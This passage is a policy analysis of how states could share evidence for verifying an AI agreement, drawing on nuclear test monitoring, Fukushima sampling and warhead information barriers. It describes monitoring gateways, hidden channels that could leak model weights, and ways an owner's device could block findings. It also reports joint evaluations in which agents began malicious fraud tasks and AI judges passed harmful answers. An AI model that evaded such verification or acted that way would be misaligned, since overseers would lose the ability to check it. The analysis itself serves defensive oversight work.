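The United States may have intelligence that it has not released. It has voiced suspicions about Chinese nuclear testing since 2019 and is still improving its ability to detect small tests. It set off an underground chemical explosion for this purpose in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Other governments must decide how much weight to give evidence they have not seen. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the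 German research institute SWP, accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but advises Germany to take the possibility of a test seriously, partly because Beijing has not offered a convincing alternative explanation.

Shared data let independent seismologists show that something had happened at the time the Americans gave, and that the public evidence did not justify Yeaw's confidence about what it was. This did not resolve the dispute, but without the data most states would have had to take either Washington's word or Beijing's.

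### Two hundred laboratories for radioactivity

The IAEA's ALMERA network, set up in 1995, measures radioactivity in the environment, such as in soil, seawater and food. Member states nominate laboratories that they expect to give reliable results after a release of radioactivity. The network had 203 member laboratories in March 2026, according to *Analytical Laboratories for the Measurement of Environmental Radioactivity (ALMERA) Network Membership List* (2026). Two belonged to the IAEA, and the other 201 were in 90 countries, including seven in China and three in Japan. The network that analyses nuclear safeguards samples has laboratories in only 13 states.

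The IAEA checks laboratories partly through proficiency tests, which more than 500 laboratories take each year, including many outside ALMERA. The tests are free, and each laboratory gets a report that helps it find the causes of its errors, according to the IAEA's *Laboratory proficiency testing*. For a 2021 test, the organisers added known amounts of four radioactive substances to seawater, plus a fifth as a surprise. Of the 85 laboratories that signed up, 71 sent in results, according to Osvath (2022), in *IAEA's underground laboratory in Monaco*.

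The IAEA also organises comparisons, in which several laboratories analyse parts of the same real sample. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the IAEA calculates a reference value from the combined results. It then divides each laboratory's difference from the reference by the uncertainty of that difference:

z = |x − x_ref| / u.

A value of z above 2.58 counts as a significant disagreement. If the reference is 100 units and the uncertainty is 3, a result of 106 gives a z of 2 and passes, while 109 gives a z of 3 and fails. About 1% of sound results will exceed 2.58 by chance, so in a set of 50 independent, sound results there is a 39% chance that at least one will look wrong. Comparisons cannot expose an error that all the laboratories share, because the reference comes from their own results, but proficiency tests can, because the organisers know how much they added to the samples.

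### The water from Fukushima

In 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its operator, TEPCO, must still pump in water to cool the damaged fuel. A treatment system called ALPS reduces most radioactive substances in this water to safety standards, but it does not remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. TEPCO dilutes the treated water with seawater before releasing it into the Pacific. The releases began on 24 August 2023 and will continue for decades.

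The IAEA concluded in July 2023 that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. Before the releases began, it compared TEPCO's measurements of the treated water with those of its own laboratories and other ALMERA members. It had also been comparing measurements of seawater, sediment and fish from the area since 2014. Osvath explains that the samples for these marine comparisons were collected, prepared and divided in Japan. The other laboratories could confirm what their samples contained, but a sceptic could still ask whether Japan had chosen them fairly.

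China was one such sceptic. Its foreign ministry said the IAEA's report was no "green light", and its customs authority announced a ban on food from ten Japanese prefectures (Hong Kong Free Press, *China bans food imports from 10 Japanese prefectures*, 2023). When the releases began, China banned all Japanese seafood (Berry and Clark, *Sparring over Seafood*, 2024). It also demanded to take its own samples.

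In a September 2024 deal with China, Japan accepted extra monitoring under the IAEA, with Chinese and other foreign experts taking part in the sampling, and China agreed to "gradually resume" seafood imports, according to Zheng and Zhuang in *China to ‘gradually’ lift ban on Japanese seafood imports*. By August 2026 there had been ten rounds of this monitoring, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Hong Kong's *More than 3 years have passed since the commencement of the discharge* (2026). One round, in June 2025, covered treated water before TEPCO diluted it, a stricter check than sampling the sea, where any problem would be much harder to detect. The IAEA reported in April 2026 that the participating laboratories' results were consistent with its original assessment.

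The Japanese government is not a neutral source, but China agrees with it on the main point. When Chinese customs reopened the market to some Japanese seafood in June 2025, it said China's own continuous sampling and testing had shown no abnormalities, according to The Standard's *China to resume import of some aquatic products from Japan*.

### Did taking part lead China to accept the result?

One might expect governments to accept findings they helped produce. The table compares the evidence about the water with China's decisions about seafood.

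| Date | Evidence or agreement | China's position on imports |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The IAEA finds the plan safe | Bans food from ten prefectures |
| August 2023 | Releases begin | Bans all Japanese seafood |
| September 2024 | Japan agrees to sampling by foreign experts | Promises to resume imports gradually |
| June 2025 | China reports no abnormalities in its own tests | Reopens to 37 prefectures and keeps the ban on ten |
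| November 2025 | No abnormal result made public | Halts imports again, according to Japanese media |
| August 2026 | Ten rounds of extra monitoring completed | Japan still asking China to re-register exporters and lift the ban on ten prefectures |

The record up to June 2025 supports the hopeful view. China rejected an IAEA report based on samples that others had collected, then changed its position after testing its own samples. Its acceptance was still only partial, and seafood from the other 37 prefectures needed Japanese certificates covering health, radioactivity and place of production, according to Business Recorder's *China resumes qualified seafood imports from some Japan regions*.

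Politics could also explain the change. China reopened its market while both countries were trying to improve relations and facing new American tariffs, according to North Shore News' *China lifts a nearly 2-year ban on seafood from Japan*. China reportedly halted imports again in November 2025, during a quarrel over remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. China reportedly told Japan that the water needed more monitoring, but given the timing, the quarrel was likely the more important reason.

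Hong Kong and Macao inspect Japanese food themselves and, according to the Japanese consulate, have never found a result above the safety standards, but both still ban seafood from ten prefectures.

Taking part seems to have changed what China says about the measurements. It has published no results that contradict the IAEA's, and it would now find it harder to claim that Japan had falsified the samples. Participation may also have given Beijing a way to relax its ban without admitting that the ban was a mistake. But a government can accept a measurement and still refuse to act on it. In an AI agreement, a state that helped show that a rival was within the training limit might still keep its sanctions for other reasons.

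### Practising on the same uranium

Investigators use nuclear forensics to try to work out where smuggled or lost nuclear material came from. The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, an informal association of scientists, police and officials founded in the mid-1990s, gives laboratories practice by sending them all the same material to analyse. The laboratories report their findings after 24 hours, one week and two months. The early deadlines are useful because police may need to know quickly whether a material is dangerous. More precise measurements take longer.

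In the group's fourth exercise, in 2014, ten laboratories estimated the age of three samples of low-enriched uranium. The method relies on uranium-234 slowly decaying into thorium-230. If purification removed all the thorium, the number of thorium atoms for each uranium-234 atom is, for material no more than a few decades old, about

R ≈ 0.0000028 × age in years.

Ten years after uranium is purified, it contains only about 28 thorium atoms for every million atoms of uranium-234, so a small measurement error can shift the estimated age by years. Thorium left over from incomplete purification makes the sample look older. Laboratories can check for this with a second pair of isotopes, uranium-235 and protactinium-231, which should give the same age.

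Most of the results agreed with one another and with the known history of the samples. Laboratories that counted atoms with a mass spectrometer generally did better than those that measured radioactive decay. An exercise like this lets a laboratory discover that its method is weak before an accusation depends on that method. But it does not entitle the laboratory to a sample in a real case, because the state that seizes the material decides who may examine it.

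The age of uranium also doesn't identify the country it came from. To find that out, investigators need records or samples from possible sources, and states usually keep these secret. The IAEA had the same problem in Iran, where it could measure the enriched uranium particles well but needed Pakistani uranium to compare them with.

### What states share and what they keep

The three arrangements share different things, and each leaves something important in the hands of a few states.

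| | Nuclear test ban | Environmental radioactivity | Nuclear forensics exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw measurements and official analysis, for all members with access | Results of the comparisons | Results of the exercise |
| Samples | Mostly none, since the main evidence is recorded signals | Parts of the same sample | The same practice material |
| Methods | Software and training | Recommended methods and tests | Experience of each other's methods |
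| Equipment | Computers for some poorer members | Mostly the laboratories' own | The laboratories' own |
| What stays with a few | Old test recordings, extra national sensors, secret intelligence | Control of the plant | Reference collections, real seized material, secret intelligence |

A state that receives everything else may still depend on a few others to interpret the data. Any member of the CTBTO can download the recording from seismic station PS23, but few have seismologists with enough experience of weak explosions to dispute American experts' interpretation of it. Training reduces this gap slowly. The gap is smaller for environmental radioactivity, where a laboratory can compare its measurement with a published safety limit.

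Reference collections and intelligence are harder to share, even if other states receive more training. For example, a state that released its whole collection of uranium data might reveal details of its weapons programme.

### What could states share about AI?

Sharing methods would be easiest. An inspectorate could give all members the same software for analysing chip images or a model's internal activity, and let them practise on older chips and open-weight models, without anyone having to reveal a secret chip design or a closed model's weights. The main drawback is that violators would learn what inspectors look for, so the inspectorate might want to keep a few tests private.

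States could also donate equipment, such as microscopes or AI chips, without revealing secrets, because the equipment contains no information about the inspected party. Computers for studying open models would be much easier to provide than a laboratory for advanced chips. Export controls might prevent some states from receiving the newest machines.

Data on AI training are harder to collect than seismic data. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Kazakhstan could record an event in China without China's permission, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. Satellites can detect a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but not what its chips are computing, so most of the useful data would have to come from inside the site with the owner's consent.

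Some of these data would reveal little. Suppose every member were told how much electricity a data centre's chips used each month, and each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second while using 1,000 watts, or 10¹² operations per joule. If the chips used one gigawatt-hour in a month, or 3.6 × 10¹² joules, they could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Any government could confirm with a calculator that the site had stayed below the example limit of 10²⁵ operations that month.

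But the calculation depends on knowing how efficient the chips are. If they were three times as efficient as declared, the same electricity could power 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would break the rule. Members would therefore still depend on whoever could examine the chips. More detailed readings might help show what kind of work the chips were doing, but they would also reveal more about the owner's operations. A reasonable compromise might be to give all members monthly totals and a small group of inspectors detailed readings.

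Whether an inspectorate can share samples depends on what they would reveal. It could buy ordinary commercial chips and send them to laboratories in several countries, revealing little that the manufacturer's rivals could not learn by buying the chips themselves. But if a state makes a chip only for its own use, each laboratory that took one apart could learn how to copy parts of it.

Closed models are the hardest case because a laboratory that receives a copy of a model's weights has the model itself, whereas one that receives part of a water sample from Fukushima learns only what is in the water. Dividing the weights among several laboratories would not help much, since most tests need the whole model. Inspectors from different countries could instead run their tests on the same copy at a site the owner controls. They would want to choose the model themselves, as they would with a water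 sample.

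## Can rivals verify without trusting each other's electronics?

When inspectors test a model at a site its owner controls, they may see false results if the owner supplies the computers for the tests. If the inspectors bring their own, the owner may fear that they will copy the model. Researchers have worked on the same problem for nuclear warheads since about 1990, because a future treaty might require states to show that they are dismantling real warheads without revealing how the warheads work.

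### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

The plutonium or uranium in a warhead gives off radiation that a nearby detector can record. A full record would be good evidence that the object is a warhead, but it would also reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only the result, usually as a green or red light.

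Both sides have to trust this device, but they fear different things. The host fears that it could leak secret data, perhaps because of a fault. The inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher, told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design a machine that gives a green light on demand. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, add that no barrier has ever satisfied both sides at once. The inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, but the host is least willing to hand it over then, because it has just processed secret data.

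A barrier can either check for a few agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare the object with a template. A template is a stored measurement of a warhead that the inspectors believe to be real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a missile. Templates allow faster measurements with simpler detectors, but they are secret, and somebody has to store them. They also have the same weakness as a reference design for a chip, since every later result is wrong if the first warhead was a fake.

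The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the first approach from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They agreed to test whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether that plutonium had no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Their experts built a prototype and found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from using such a system.

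The experts did not settle how the IAEA would know that nobody had tampered with the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the two states might need 18 months to review it. They preferred to have the states build several copies, from which the IAEA would take one away to examine and seal the others. This works well against a state that rigs every copy, but if it rigged only one in ten, the IAEA would have a 10% chance of picking it.

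The project ended without an agreement, mainly because the two governments disagreed about what to submit and then lost interest. The equipment was also hard to examine. The system American researchers developed for the project used five computers, according to Kütt and Glaser, and its successor ran on Windows XP.

### Dismantling a pretend bomb

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of warheads. Britain could not simply show Norway a warhead, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. The two countries instead designed an information barrier together and each built one, according to their 2010 paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*. The first version detected radioactive cobalt, which stood in for plutonium.

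Britain and Norway tested it in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. To avoid leaking real secrets, the countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors. Over several days, the hosts dismantled a pretend bomb inside closed rooms. The inspectors measured the containers before and after each stage. They also sealed doors and containers with glue containing random patterns of glitter, which they photographed and later compared. The barrier correctly confirmed the cobalt all four times it was used. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process.

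The exercise left out the hardest parts. The hosts supplied all the equipment inside the secure area, and nobody checked it for tampering. Norway and the United Kingdom also acknowledged that none of the measures could confirm that the object was the declared weapon, so a container with the right cobalt but no weapon would have passed.

The inspectors who were confident in 2009 also came from a country that knows how to dismantle nuclear weapons. In December 2010, the Norwegians played the inspectors at a British weapons site. Their hosts, under orders to put security first, gave them no building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The Norwegians therefore could not judge how well the seals would work or whether a host could fool the detector, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The comparison is not quite fair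 because the 2010 exercise covered only a preparatory visit, but it suggests that a trustworthy barrier is of limited use to inspectors who know too little about what surrounds it.

The barrier improved. In 2012 the two countries tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, where it checked whether the share of plutonium-239 was above a threshold. They wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level language and one much closer to machine code, to find out which would be easier to check for tampering. Inspectors could also ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then take the original away to examine it. Even after a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is where a hidden switch would do the most harm.

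In 2015 the barrier was still a research tool. By then the two governments had concluded that states without nuclear weapons could help to track a warhead through its dismantling, and that their involvement would be vital for other countries to accept the results. They could not say what role such states might have in proving that the first object was a real weapon. The work has continued in other forms. Norway's radiation protection authority, DSA, describes a more recent exercise in New Mexico with Sweden, the United States and Britain, which tested continuous monitoring of nuclear sites.

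### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough for both sides to understand completely. They built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and worked out its entire circuit. Its designers are also unlikely to have hidden a backdoor for cheating in warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned, and such a slow processor leaves little room for hidden software.

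The device uses a template. It records about 262,000 gamma rays, sorts them into twelve energy ranges and compares the count in each range, M, with the count in the template, T:

χ² = Σ(Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ.

Suppose there were only three ranges, with template counts of 100, 200 and 50. An object with counts of 110, 190 and 50 would score 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, which is a close match. One with counts of 150, 150 and 50 would score 37.5. The two sides would have to negotiate in advance the highest score that still produces a green light, because real warheads of the same type differ a little.

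In tests with small radioactive sources, the device detected subtle differences within two to three minutes. Nobody has tried it on a warhead. It also contains parts other than the processor, including a converter that turns the detector's signal into numbers, and tampering there could falsify the result even if the processor worked correctly. Factories still make 6502s, so inspectors would have to confirm that theirs were old or examine them under a microscope, which is far easier with 4,200 transistors than with billions.

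The approach cannot simply carry over to AI. A 6502 runs at about a million cycles a second. Even at one operation per cycle, it would need more than 30 years to repeat one second of work by an AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Designers of AI verification systems therefore try to give the trusted electronics only small jobs.

### Fingerprints of everything that passes

Two proposals try to do without any processor that both sides have to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for all data entering or leaving a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, fits such devices into a complete inspection system. Both would work with AI chips already in use, so nobody would have to search those chips for hardware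 Trojans.

The gateway relies on cryptographic hashes, the short fingerprints that inspectors could also use to identify a model. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into a string of 64 letters and digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find a second file with the same hash. If the verifier had received the full hash of "hello", the owner could not later claim that the message was "Hello". A verifier could guess a message this short and check the guess against the hash, but a block of ordinary network traffic contains far too much to guess.

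Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in the data centre. A network tap copies the question, the answer and everything else on the cable. The tap belongs to the verifier, so the data centre's owner has reason to fear it. It therefore sends out only fingerprints of this data, over an optical fibre with a splitter in it. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that the light divides between them. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

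One branch goes to the owner, who calculates the same fingerprints from a separate copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The owner's equipment then receives and retransmits the signal, in case the tap has hidden something in the timing or shape of the light pulses. Because the owner could alter the fingerprints at this step, a second splitter sends the outgoing signal back to the verifier's device, which checks that nothing has changed. The design thus addresses both fears that information barriers raise, without requiring either side to trust the other's electronics.

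Some parts of a network message have to be random for security, and whoever chose them could use them to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have both sides choose. Each side's device picks a long string of zeros and ones and publishes a fingerprint of that string. Once both fingerprints are published, the devices reveal their strings. The gateway compares the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its own string before learning the other's.

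### Repeating a sample of the work

The fingerprints prove nothing until somebody checks what lies behind them. The owner has to keep the original data, or be able to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya then proposes the following steps, which take place in a guarded room inside the data centre:

1. The verifier picks some of the stored fingerprints at random.
2. The owner brings the matching data into the room, with the details needed to repeat the calculation.
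3. Each party's trusted device checks that the data produce the fingerprints the verifier received.
4. Each device has the calculation repeated and compares the result with the recorded one.
5. Software looks for breaches of the rules, such as a model that is not on an approved list.
6. The devices compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
7. A short result goes to both sides over another fibre with splitters.

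There would be at least three devices, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should share as few components and as little software as possible, so that one flaw cannot affect them all.

As with sampling chips, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching an owner who has misreported 1% of the records, whatever the size of the data centre. Unlike a teardown, repeating a calculation destroys nothing, and machines can run these checks every day. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so false records would have to pass future checks as well as current ones.

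Repeating a calculation can give a different result, because computers round and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice, for a total of 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then rounds 1.008 to 1.01. An AI chip performs billions of such additions. An innocent difference could look like cheating, but a system that tolerated every small difference would leave room to hide information. Cankaya would have owners log the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together, because these determine the order of the additions. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly in this way for a model with four billion weights, but the program is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

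### What the designs leave open

When Cankaya and colleagues published the gateway design in June 2026, nobody had tested the whole device in hardware. Engineers already use its main components elsewhere, for example to monitor stock exchanges, and the team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. But a demonstration would show only that the device works. A treaty would also need evidence that skilled attackers cannot defeat it, because a state could practise its attack in secret on a replica.

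The design also depends on the gateway being the only way for data to leave. Someone has to watch who enters the building and what they carry, and check that no cable or radio link bypasses the taps. Cankaya considers physical monitoring necessary for the foreseeable future and suggests guards of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Searching a chip for hidden circuits is a rare skill, but many more states could learn to inspect the guarding and cabling that this design relies on instead. The design does not address undeclared data centres.

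Some hidden channels would remain even with good guards. The largest is in the text that models produce, because an observer cannot tell whether every word is the one the declared model would have chosen. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this channel could leak an entire large model from a very large data centre within days. Repeating the calculations exactly would close most of this channel. They regard the rest as much narrower but doubt that anyone can reduce the leakage to zero.

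More basically, taps on the outer cables reveal only what leaves a data centre, not what its chips compute. A secret training run could use a large share of the chips and produce almost no traffic until the finished model left the building. Misreporting 1% of the records could therefore hide much more than 1% of the computing. To check the training limit in the example rule, inspectors would want a second kind of evidence. Cankaya suggests memory tests and taps on the connections between chips, though these taps would be harder and more expensive to build. In a memory test, the verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data and then asks the machine to return randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A machine that returns every piece in time has no room left for a secret model. These tests are at an early stage.

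The rule that all devices must agree before anything leaves the room protects the owner's secrets, but it also lets every party with a device block a finding. If the verifier's device found a violation, a dishonest owner could make its own device disagree. The verifier would then learn that the devices disagreed, but not what its own had found. The disagreement would trigger an investigation, which Cankaya leaves for the parties to define, and the owner could blame a faulty chip. An agreement could limit how often devices may disagree, or make the third party's result decisive, in which case much would depend on who had made that party's device.

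### Whose chip can a small state trust?

This would make verification more credible between two rivals that both make chips, because neither would have to find a Trojan in the other's hardware or take the other's word. Other states would gain less. Cankaya treats every processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party that relies on it made and assembled it at home, so a state with no chip factory would have no trusted device. As with mutual inspections, that state could reasonably believe the United States and China if both reported that all was well. But if their devices disagreed, it could not run its own check.

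Taken literally, the rule is hard to meet even for the United States, because TSMC makes most American-designed AI chips in Taiwan. Cankaya's solution is to divide the work between a simple, domestically made device and a fast AI chip that nobody trusts. The simple device gives the chip the inputs of a calculation but withholds the answer that the owner claimed, so the chip cannot copy it. The chip returns its result, and the simple device compares it with the claimed answer.

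The table shows why this division matters by comparing an AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second with a modest processor that performs 10¹⁰, for a model with 100 billion weights. It assumes that both processors run at full speed and that the model needs two operations per weight for each answer token and six for each training token.

| Work to repeat | Operations | AI chip | Modest processor |
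|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.2 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| 300 such answers | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 minute | 69 days |
| One training step on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 hours | 19 years |
| A thousandth of a training run on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²¹ | 104 days | 28,500 years |

A state with a hundred modest processors of its own could repeat 300 answers in less than a day. But the limit in the example covers training, and the state could not repeat any useful part of a training run with those processors. To do that, it would need AI chips from one of the rivals, controlled by its own simple device.

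This arrangement protects against a chip that forges a particular answer, but less well against one that can work out some other way which answer the owner wants. A cautious state could buy fast chips from both the United States and China and accept a result only when both sets of chips produced it. The two suppliers would be unlikely to help each other cheat, but either government could refuse to sell.

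Comparing two results takes little computation, so a state with an old or basic chip factory could probably make a device for it. The tap is harder to make. A single fast connection carries 100 gigabits a second, or 12.5 billion bytes, so a processor that handled one byte in each of a million cycles a second would be 12,500 times too slow. Cankaya and colleagues expect to build taps from programmable chips that can keep up, but few states make those chips. Most members of an agreement would therefore import the tap, the AI chip and probably the comparing device.

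### Hardware that everyone has examined

These states might do better with equipment that all parties have examined together. Baker and colleagues include mutually vetted network taps among their six layers of verification and give flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) as an example. In FlexHEG proposals, a small processor in a tamper-resistant case beside the AI chips checks whether the chips' work follows agreed rules. Baker and colleagues also call for small computing clusters that both sides can guard, and for open designs of the most important security features that anyone could study.

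One good examination could serve many states. Twenty governments could send experts to review the same design, watch the device being made and choose random samples for laboratory testing. A state with no factory would then have a device it had some reason to trust. The British and Norwegian experience gives this idea some support. Norway had no warheads, but it helped write the specification of the barrier and built a barrier itself. In 2015 both countries still believed that joint design can help create confidence.

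The same experience is also the best argument against it, because in three decades nobody produced a barrier that both a host and an inspector would accept for real warheads, although the task was much simpler than checking AI training. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that rival states can both trust, since a factory can alter a chip in ways a microscope does not show. The strongest FlexHEG-style taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the AI chips, and that hardware would take longer to introduce than a device attached to a cable.

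Cankaya's objection is much weaker for very simple chips, the one thing the nuclear researchers managed to build. Cankaya and colleagues also accept that open designs and supply chains could add protection, although their gateway does not depend on them. The two approaches could therefore be combined. Each rival would rely on its own device, and a jointly examined chip, simple enough for many states to understand, would compare the results for everyone else. This third device would also be harder for either rival to dismiss if the first two disagreed.

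### Evidence that needs no laboratory

People who work in a data centre may know about a violation even if its chips have no record of it. A state without a chip industry could take part on equal terms in whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, since these need lawyers, interviewers and perhaps safe housing for witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report a violation without publishing trade secrets.

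A secret violation is much more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance a year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report within a year is 18% with 20 people and 95% with 300. A government that planned a violation would therefore keep the group small, choose loyal people and threaten the rest. The same threat may silence all of them, so their chances of reporting may not be independent.

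A witness can also lie, or work for a rival's intelligence service, and other governments may have no way to tell. The fingerprints would help test the witness's claim. If a witness said that a secret model had left a data centre on a certain night, the verifier could pick that night's fingerprints instead of a random sample and ask the owner for the data behind them. If the story were false, the data would probably show it. An owner who could not produce the data would fail the check, and any government could understand that without examining a chip.

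## How could more states take part in inspecting chips and models?

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union already test AI models together. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain took over as coordinator when the name changed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

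By October 2026 the network had published three joint tests. The institutes ran them to try out methods, not to check whether anyone had broken a rule, but the tests are useful evidence of how well several governments can agree about the same model.

### One model, three scores

In a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers and the United States 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and that they had set different limits on answer length. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore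 AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

On a reading test, Britain measured the model's score at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7, even though nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. If an agreement had set a limit of 80 on this test, one honest inspector would have reported a violation and two would have reported compliance.

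The second exercise, completed in early 2025, tested whether two open-weight models refused harmful requests as reliably in nine other languages as in English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the models, a third AI model judged the answers, and people at the institutes checked its judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that these people disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common disagreement, the AI judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

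People also disagreed with one another. French and English reviewers read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to help an offender. Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* did not work as a test under Canadian law because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. If an AI agreement banned models that give dangerous help, its members would have to define such help precisely, or inspectors could reach different findings from the same answers.

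In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of private information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for details, people counted this as a failure, but some AI judges counted it as a pass.

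In tests of hacking ability led by Britain, the institutes changed one setting at a time. One model used up its allowance of text on about 81% of the difficult tasks it failed. Doubling the allowance hardly improved its results, so an inspector who saw only that it had run out could have overestimated its ability. Making answers more random reduced this model's success but barely changed the other model's. Inspectors who used only one setting could therefore rank two models wrongly.

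All three exercises tested how models behave. None appears to have examined a model's weights or internal activity, although most of the models were open-weight. The network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guidance covers the choice of tests, settings, scoring and record-keeping, so it should help prevent discrepancies like those in the pilot.

### Who ran the models?

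An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. They distinguished designing the tests from controlling the computers and the access to models. The table gives the number of exercises in which each institute had each role.

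| Institute | Ran models | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts | Any recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| European Union | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

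Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan experts who could best spot the errors in Kiswahili had little control over the judges.

Canada has no recorded model runs either, so national wealth does not explain the pattern. Both countries may have preferred to specialise in language work, and the reports may omit some of their work. But neither has publicly shown that it could repeat the tests alone.

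Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. They rated only two as highly independent, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by South African universities. Both teams controlled their computing and the design of their tests. Control and independence are linked partly by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But some of the projects needed little hardware. Sunbird used high-end chips for a total of about 20 hours. In a study led from Barcelona, the analysis ran on a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the ultrasound scans but had no recorded part in that analysis, and more chips alone would not have given them a say in the results.

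Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test lead at least one group of tasks, run the models directly, keep the data and tools afterwards, and have the right to publish separately. This would be fairly easy for open-weight models. For closed models, the developer would have to give more institutes direct access instead of relying on a lead institute.

### China's separate institutions

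China is not a member of the network, which left it out at the start, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). It has no recorded role in any of the three exercises. Its nearest equivalent to the other countries' institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several existing Chinese organisations. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test advanced models.

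According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China still lacks an evaluator with clear authority over the most advanced models, and no single American institution is in charge of evaluating them either. It may therefore be unclear whom to invite to a joint test.

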